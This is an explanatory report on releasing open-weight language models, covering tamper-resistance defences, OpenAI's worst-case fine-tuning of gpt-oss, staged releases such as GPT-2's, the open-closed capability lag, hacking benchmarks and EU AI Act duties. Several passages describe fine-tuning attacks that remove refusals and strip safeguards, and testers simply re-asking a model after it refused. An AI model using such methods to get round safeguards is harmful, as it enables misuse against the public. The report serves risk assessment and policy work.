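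Developers of defences against fine-tuning often report that a protected model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. These defences tend to fail much sooner when other teams test them. According to Casper and colleagues, the most fine-tuning that any defence has withstood in outside tests is several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Those that last longer usually damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

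*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls TAR promising but at an early stage. O'Brien and colleagues were more sceptical and left it out of their comparison. They found it expensive and delicate, and two other teams had already reported that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and harmed unrelated abilities.

Part of the gap between the makers' results and those of outside testers comes from the choice of attack. A defence that resists an attack using one learning rate or dataset may fail against another, and its makers tend to test the attacks they trained it to resist. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field, because studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Shared tests would at least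 let a developer compare two defences before choosing one.

No defence can make tampering impossible, because a determined group with enough data and computing can train any model to do what its developer tried to prevent. The realistic aim is to increase the data and computing they need. By that standard, withstanding several hundred training steps is very little protection. At present, tamper-resistant training is worth adding to data filtering, but a developer shouldn't count on it when deciding whether to publish a capable model.

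### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Outsiders can change a published model, so developers learn little about what people could do with it by testing only the version they release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers acted as the attacker to estimate how dangerous the model could become if a skilled group deliberately trained it for harm (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

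OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused and retained its general abilities. They then trained the model further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

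OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the capability level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

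For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High. For the second, they used three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point higher on one, lower on three | Best or about level |
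| Four biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking competition problems | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The altered model answered written biology questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from using the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model hadn't refused the test problems and browsing rarely found anything useful. Most of its failures there came from general problems such as managing time badly or stopping too early.

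OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected the release to add a small amount of risk, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But the study could understate the danger in other ways, because the training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might find a better method later. Wallace and colleagues also didn't put the filtered-out biology documents back into the training, which they say might have raised the scores further.

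METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight adopted and one partly addressed, which may explain the difference. One change corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance, and OpenAI then ran all the models again.

The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was METR's request for clear criteria defining High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders can check how gpt-oss compares with o3, but without those thresholds they can't check whether o3 was itself safely below High.

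METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR reviewed only the method. OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the weights, or what might happen if a better-funded group, such as a biology company, retrained the model heavily and published the result.

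Özcan and colleagues criticise the decision because it rested on a moving target and on OpenAI's internal rules, without external oversight. The claim about oversight is a little too strong, given the work of METR and SecureBio, but neither organisation could have stopped the release. The criticism of the moving target is harder to answer, because if each developer has to show only that its model is about as dangerous as the last one, many small increases can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger themselves and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

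The assumed attacker also can't train a capable model from scratch, despite having a budget of millions of dollars. That budget would have covered the final training of the larger Olmo 3, whose recipe Ai2 published three months later. The assumption becomes less reliable as fully open models improve, although Olmo 3 may not match gpt-oss on dangerous biology.

The results also describe models from mid-2025, so a later and much larger release such as Kimi K3 would need its own test. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, and Özcan and colleagues found no comparable evaluation of either company's models.

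### What developers report about safeguards

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten language models to find out how common such precautions are. In October 2025, they identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a language model that year, and chose the most popular model or family from each. The selection includes Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss.

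| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing what the model can do after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

Even the six mentions of data give little detail. Those for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are no more than three sentences long, and some of the six concern later safety training rather than pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues similarly complained that several leading developers said they filtered their pretraining data, but none stated precisely what they removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked.

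A developer may have taken precautions that its report leaves out, so these figures measure only what developers disclose. The selection also favours popular models, so it leaves out Ai2's Olmo, whose training data outsiders can check without relying on a report.

There is little work on tracing partly because it is also technically difficult. A developer can hide a distinctive pattern in a model's weights or behaviour to recognise copies later, but fine-tuning, rounding the weights or merging two models can make the pattern undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to find out whether one descends from the other. Doing this across Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods don't handle a model with several parents well. Tracing could show which model people had misused and how far a dangerous version had spread, but it would not stop misuse.

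Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to do better, since safeguards for open weights cost money and give only partial protection. There are some signs of change. The report on GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, mentions none of the five safeguards, but in November 2026 Z.AI staff helped write Tse and colleagues' framework. In it, they argue that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs at lower levels of capability than closed developers do, because they can't add further protection once the weights are out.

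## How long withholding a model delays others, and how much risk a release adds

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a developer who doubts its safeguards may delay publishing the weights or never publish them. This protects people only until someone else releases a model that can do the same things. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019, and within months students at two universities had trained their own versions.

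### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company worried people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It published only the smallest model in February, and the others in May, August and November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

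During the nine months, OpenAI let four research groups use the larger models to study questions such as how easily generated disinformation fools people and what extremists might do with GPT-2. Its staff also watched public forums and saw some people discuss misuse, but those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and such discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues found no significant attempt to act on the ideas, though they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Their finding doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may not have been much use for fraud or propaganda.

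In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they started from the published training code of Grover, a similar model, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so they rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. Their model had about the same perplexity as GPT-2 on most test texts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a value of 20 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

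Gokaslan and Cohen estimated that the computing for their replica of GPT-2 would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it for free. They argued that OpenAI's delay protected nobody because so many people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released its own largest GPT-2 model about three months later. By then, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy no longer worked, because motivated people could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already published. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

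Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size a few months earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, again with free computing from Google. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Before he made his final decision, Leahy learned with OpenAI's help that his copy was much worse than the original.

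| Test text | Perplexity of GPT-2 (lower is better) | Perplexity of Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he says in his *Addendum* that his model probably wrote less convincing text than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He blames differences in the training setup. Gokaslan and Cohen probably did better because they reused settings that had already worked for Grover. After talking to other researchers, Leahy still decided not to release his model, partly because someone might use it as a head start on a better one and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message about caution.

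A staged release also fails if the weights leak between stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

Two students could not afford to train a model near today's frontier. Withholding a model now usually delays others until a well-funded company publishes the weights of a comparable one. The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

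The research institute Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in the period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

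The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's researchers used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as level with an older one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of their statistical resamples. When they instead required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. By the stricter test, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

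Even six months may underestimate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their strongest, so outsiders can't test and score those models. The lag varies by subject too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

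*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses two kinds of test to measure the lag in hacking ability. One consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, ranging in difficulty from technical beginner to expert. The other puts the model in a simulated network and measures how far it gets in a long attack. The best known of these simulations has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

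| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Long simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for models it tested in 2025. It treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. When a model gets stuck halfway, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan.

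Other tests give somewhat different results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across several fields, according to Signal and Syntax. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. This fits AISI's results, because spotting a flaw in code takes much less time than breaking into a network.

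It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking overall. AISI's figures for hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose slightly, from three months to four. The lag also varies a lot between models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but didn't fully match it.

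AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much better at hacking than their predecessors. Kimi K3, released three months later, did not match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models. Forkast (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 real flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%.

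### A formula for the delay

Someone who can't download a comparable model has to train one. Suppose that this costs $C$ today, that the person can spend $B$, and that the cost falls by a factor of $k$ each year as chips and training methods improve. After $t$ years the cost is $C/k^t$, and the person can afford it once that has fallen to $B$:

$$\frac{C}{k^{t}} = B \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln k}$$

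| Cost today | Budget | Delay if cost falls threefold a year | Delay if cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $10 million | $1 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $2.75 million (the larger Olmo 3) | $100,000 | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| $50,000 (the Brown copy of GPT-2, in 2019) | $1,000 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |

The formula is only illustrative, and $k$ is its least certain part. We can check it roughly using GPT-2. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy's software could train the smallest GPT-2 for about $20. If cost is proportional to the number of weights, Gokaslan and Cohen's $50,000 corresponds to about $4,100 for a model that small in 2019. A fall from $4,100 to $20 in under five years is roughly threefold a year. But the two runs used different data, and possibly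 different amounts of it, so this doesn't establish the rate for larger models.

Several things the formula omits can make the real delay longer. Leahy had enough hardware but not enough skill, and his first attempt failed. A copier also has to find and clean the training data and, if the developer keeps its method secret, work out how to build the model. OpenAI and Meta described the designs of GPT-2 and LLaMA in papers, but developers of closed models now publish much less.

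The formula also omits factors that shorten the delay. Leahy spent less than $1,000 of his own money, so by the formula he would have had to wait years, but Google gave him computing power within months. Distillation lets a developer skip some of the work. It may help less with hacking, because closed models refuse many requests to write exploits and so give a copier few examples. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does poorly on exploits.

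The largest omission is that most people never need to train the model themselves. A group with $100,000 would have to wait 4.2 years to reproduce a $10 million model, but only six months to download a comparable one if a richer company published it then. A company can therefore delay others by years only if every other company that could train such a model also withholds its models. It may also end the delay by publishing its own model, as Meta did when it published a version of Muse Spark after six months.

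### Marginal risk, applied to a cyberattack

A release can only add to the risk that already exists. Marginal risk is the difference between what people can do with the new model and what they could already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how and against whom.
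2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people can defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that it was not enough to tell how much risk open models added. There is more evidence now, at least on hacking. The release of Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 is a useful example.

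The threat in this example is a criminal group that breaks into company networks to steal data and demand a ransom. It has competent programmers and some money, but nobody who specialises in finding new vulnerabilities. These details matter because a model that helps a beginner may be useless to an intelligence agency. Zhang recommends that testers specify six things about an attacker in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

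**The existing risk.** Such groups were using hacking tools they could buy or download long before language models existed. They can also use closed models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report growing evidence, from analyses by AI companies, that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real attacks. These companies mostly see what happens on their own services, so the evidence probably covers closed models better than open-weight ones. By July 2026 such a group could also have downloaded GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

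Companies already defend themselves by updating their software, watching their networks for intruders and keeping backups. If attackers use a closed model, its provider may notice and close their account.

**The evidence of added risk.** K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, which the group already had. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so the release added modest ability at this task. It may have added more on longer attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly tested model scored zero on its CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of the problems in early 2026, and K3 has now done so too. Irregular thinks K3 falls short of the best closed models mainly in keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks.

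Safeguards did little to reduce this risk. TechInformed reports that K3 completed a simulated network attack and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap. AISI calculates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Repeated attempts help if success is partly luck, but not if the model always fails at the same step. K3 is so large that our group would have to rent or buy powerful servers to run it privately.

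There are some documented cases of misuse outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, a malicious program that sent requests to the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face. The model wrote commands that the program used to collect information and documents from infected computers. An ordinary script could have done the same, so the model probably added little, and the attackers relied on Hugging Face, which could have cut off their access. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on the open-weight model Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed model Grok, which suggests that criminals will use either kind of model if it works. The evidence of harm is much stronger for image generators, which people have modified to make child sexual abuse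 material.

Companies can defend against AI-assisted attacks much as they do against other attacks, but they have to act faster. AISI says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get basic security right and to use AI in their defences. Many organisations will be slow to do so.

AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they may make an attack look easier than it would be on a real network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so a determined group might do better. Nobody knows how often criminals use such models privately.

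On this evidence, K3 probably made our group somewhat more dangerous than GLM-5.2 would have. Nobody can yet estimate how many attacks or how much damage to expect from that added danger.

### Objections to measuring only the added risk

If ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 10%, together they raise it to about 2.6 times the original level, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative trend from time to time and adjust the threshold for release.

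A related problem is that each release becomes the baseline for the next. A developer releasing a model in June 2026 would have compared it with GLM-5.2's score of 24% on ExploitBench. By August, the developer would have compared it with K3's 32%, and the same model would have seemed to add less risk. Developers could also report the risk relative to a fixed date. The increase since the end of 2025, when no public model could solve anything on CyScenarioBench, looks much larger than the step from GLM-5.2 to K3.

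Developers can also choose a baseline that suits them. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is hard to establish. A developer can truthfully say that a closed model is already better at hacking, but that model's owner can monitor and suspend users. The comparison should therefore include how easily an attacker can access each model and what happens when someone notices the misuse.

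Supporters of open release reply that the assessment must also count benefits to defenders. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own servers to look for weaknesses without sending its code to another company. Zhang doubts that this will be enough, because an attacker needs to find only one way in, while defenders have to guard all of them and can't fully trust AI tools that still make mistakes. Zhang cites an early expert poll in which many expected AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

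The risk a release adds depends largely on how quickly defenders fix the software weaknesses they find. A tool that finds weaknesses helps defenders more than attackers if most weaknesses are repaired within days, since a repair protects everyone who installs it. When repairs take months, attackers can use the same tool in the meantime. An open release gives the tool to both sides on the same day, so a developer that wants to favour defenders can give them access before releasing it openly.

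AISI sees the lag as preparation time, when companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. A few months is enough to repair a program that its makers still maintain, but not to replace old industrial equipment or pass a law that makes DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. A delay is also wasted if the people who need to prepare have no access to the model and don't know what is coming.

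The value of the delay also depends on how many developers are close behind. If Z.AI had never published GLM-5.2 in June, anyone who wanted an open-weight model that good at hacking would have had to wait only until K3 came out in July. A developer gains the most time for others by withholding a model that is far ahead of every alternative. Caution matters most with such a model, because publishing it would also add the most risk.

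### How the November 2026 framework sets thresholds

Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, have tried to turn these considerations into a procedure for deciding when to publish. They take their definitions of unacceptable outcomes (red lines) and early warning signs (yellow lines) from a general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. To apply these to open weights, they consider four factors:

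- **Deployment environment:** where and under what supervision people will run the model. With open weights, this could be anywhere and with no supervision.
- **Threat source:** who could misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do after a skilled group has fine-tuned it for harm, rather than what the released version does.
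- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good computer security.

A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. The developer then places it in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others have altered the model for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
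| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional safeguards | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers the model as a hosted service while it evaluates the risk of publishing the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Under the framework, marginal risk also determines how much testing a model needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at about the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only simpler checks. Developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the model's design, the tools it can use or how they release it.

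This list of considerations is sensible, but it sets no numerical limits. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Adjusting the effort to the gap with closed models also has a drawback, because closed models keep getting better at hacking. An open-weight model could become dangerous while still being far enough behind them to qualify for lighter checks.

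Tse and colleagues say that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, depending on how resilient each society is. But anyone can copy published weights across borders, so a developer can't release them only to countries with good defences. A cautious developer would therefore have to base its decision on places that are poorly prepared, and the framework includes no method for doing this.

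Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026, as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then gave more people access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners a chance to find problems while Z.AI could still withhold the model. The framework doesn't state what test result would have led Z.AI to withhold it.

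## What governments require, and the dispute over restricting open models

Z.AI voluntarily tested GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, but other developers can choose not to run such tests. The European Union legally requires some of these precautions for the largest models. In the United States they were still mostly voluntary in late 2026, and much of the political argument there was about whether to discourage people from using Chinese models.

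### Duties and exemptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, roughly those that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

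The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. They apply wherever the provider is based, even if the model is free. If a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the site.

| Provider's duty | Free and open-source model | The same, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
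| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack | Does not apply | Required |

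The Commission justifies the exemptions partly by the benefits of open models for research and the economy. It also argues that a developer who publishes the weights, the design and instructions for use has been fairly transparent. But these materials don't reveal much about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. The summary helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work. It doesn't have to let anyone rebuild the dataset, which is the aim of the Open Source Initiative's definition.

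The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses this risk, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach. An open licence makes a model more transparent but no less dangerous, so it is reasonable to require the same risk assessment as for a closed model.

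A provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Pointing to safeguards won't change the classification, because the Commission treats them as part of the risk reduction the provider must carry out anyway. This matters especially for open-weight models, since users can remove many safeguards.

Some of the duties don't fit published weights well. Under the Act, a provider must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life, but it can't patch copies on other people's computers. Preventing theft of the weights is also pointless once anyone can download them. Providers therefore have to take most useful measures before publication.

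### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission hasn't ruled on individual licences in its guidelines, but we can apply its criteria to the licences compared earlier.

| Licence | Likely to qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | Yes | They require little beyond keeping notices |
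| GPL | Yes | The Commission accepts a duty to share copies on the same terms |
| BLOOM's RAIL | Uncertain | The Commission allows safety restrictions if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria |
| Llama 4 Community License | No | Companies above a set number of users need separate permission |
| Kimi K3 License | No | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |

A licence that forbids certain dangerous uses can't be open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, but it may qualify for the EU exemption. The restrictions must address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, so BLOOM's long list of forbidden uses could be too broad.

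The Commission also looks for hidden forms of payment. A provider loses the exemptions if people can reach the model only through its own website and have to watch paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for security. Meta asks for a name and date of birth before a download, so even if it removed the limit on large companies, it would need to show that it collects these details only for security to qualify for the exemptions.

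A provider doesn't need to publish its training data or code to qualify for the exemptions. Alibaba could therefore release a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and get the same ones as Ai2 gets for Olmo 3, although outsiders can learn far more about Olmo.

### OpenLLaMA and Olmo 3 against the thresholds

The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. It suggests estimating the training compute with the formula used earlier and accepts an error of up to 30%.

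| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above $10^{23}$? | Above $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 7B | $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ | No | No |
| Largest LLaMA | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes | No |
| Olmo 3 32B | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes | No |

OpenLLaMA is at less than half of the lower threshold, so Geng and Liu probably have no duties under these rules. That fits the Commission's intentions. It raised the threshold after a consultation because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research. The threshold is only a guide, though, and the rules could still cover a model below it if that model were unusually versatile.

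Olmo 3 32B is above the lower threshold but used only about a ninth of the compute that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. The estimate covers the three stages of training the base model, including both midtraining runs, because the Commission counts the compute behind every set of weights that a developer merges. It leaves out the later training, but an upper limit is easy to calculate. The Commission gives the top speed of an H100 processor as 989 trillion operations per second. If all 1,024 processors had run at that speed for the full 56 days, they would have performed

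$$1{,}024 \times (56 \times 86{,}400\ \text{s}) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \approx 4.9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is still only half of the upper threshold.

If the Act covers Olmo 3, Ai2 therefore needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but it can skip the documentation duties if its licence qualifies. The summary should be easy to write, since Ai2 publishes the training data. The Act may not cover Olmo 3, however, because a model counts as on the market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and Ai2 is a non-profit that gives its models away.

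These thresholds don't fully account for distillation. A developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. A student model could therefore come close to the abilities of a model trained with much more compute while staying below $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Commission could still designate it, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

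### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the European Commission's test, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at a change that uses a third as much compute as the original training. Its *General FAQ* says that people who modify models will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and will then have to document only their own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the safety duties.

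For Olmo 3 32B, a third of the original compute is about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on its own manuals will use far less, so the rule spares thousands of small developers a great deal of paperwork.

The rule also misses the modifications that matter most for misuse. Even the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used far less than a third of the original compute, and removing refusals usually takes less still, so someone who strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result will almost never reach the threshold. The Commission could apply its broader test and argue that the change raised systemic risk significantly, but that would go against its own guide figure.

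A developer outside Europe can also try to avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU market. A company that then builds the model into a European product becomes the provider instead. Meta's Llama 4 policy may not exclude the EU market sufficiently, because it bars European companies from building on the model but lets them use other companies' products that include it.

### The first enforcement steps

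The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. With open weights, evaluation is most useful then, because a recall wouldn't reach existing copies.

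The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set to some developers of advanced models, covering safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks about compliance. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission has not named any.

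These requests show that more than 30 companies had not published a summary a year after the duty began. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the rules, and some of these companies may have older models with a later deadline. Publishing a summary is one of the few duties that the Act imposes on both open and closed models.

### American testing and the Chinese models

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

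By 2026 the government had become more worried, mainly about hacking. In April Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and in June President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. On 4 August officials described the testing framework to AI companies at a private meeting. The framework did not cover open-weight models, including those from China, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

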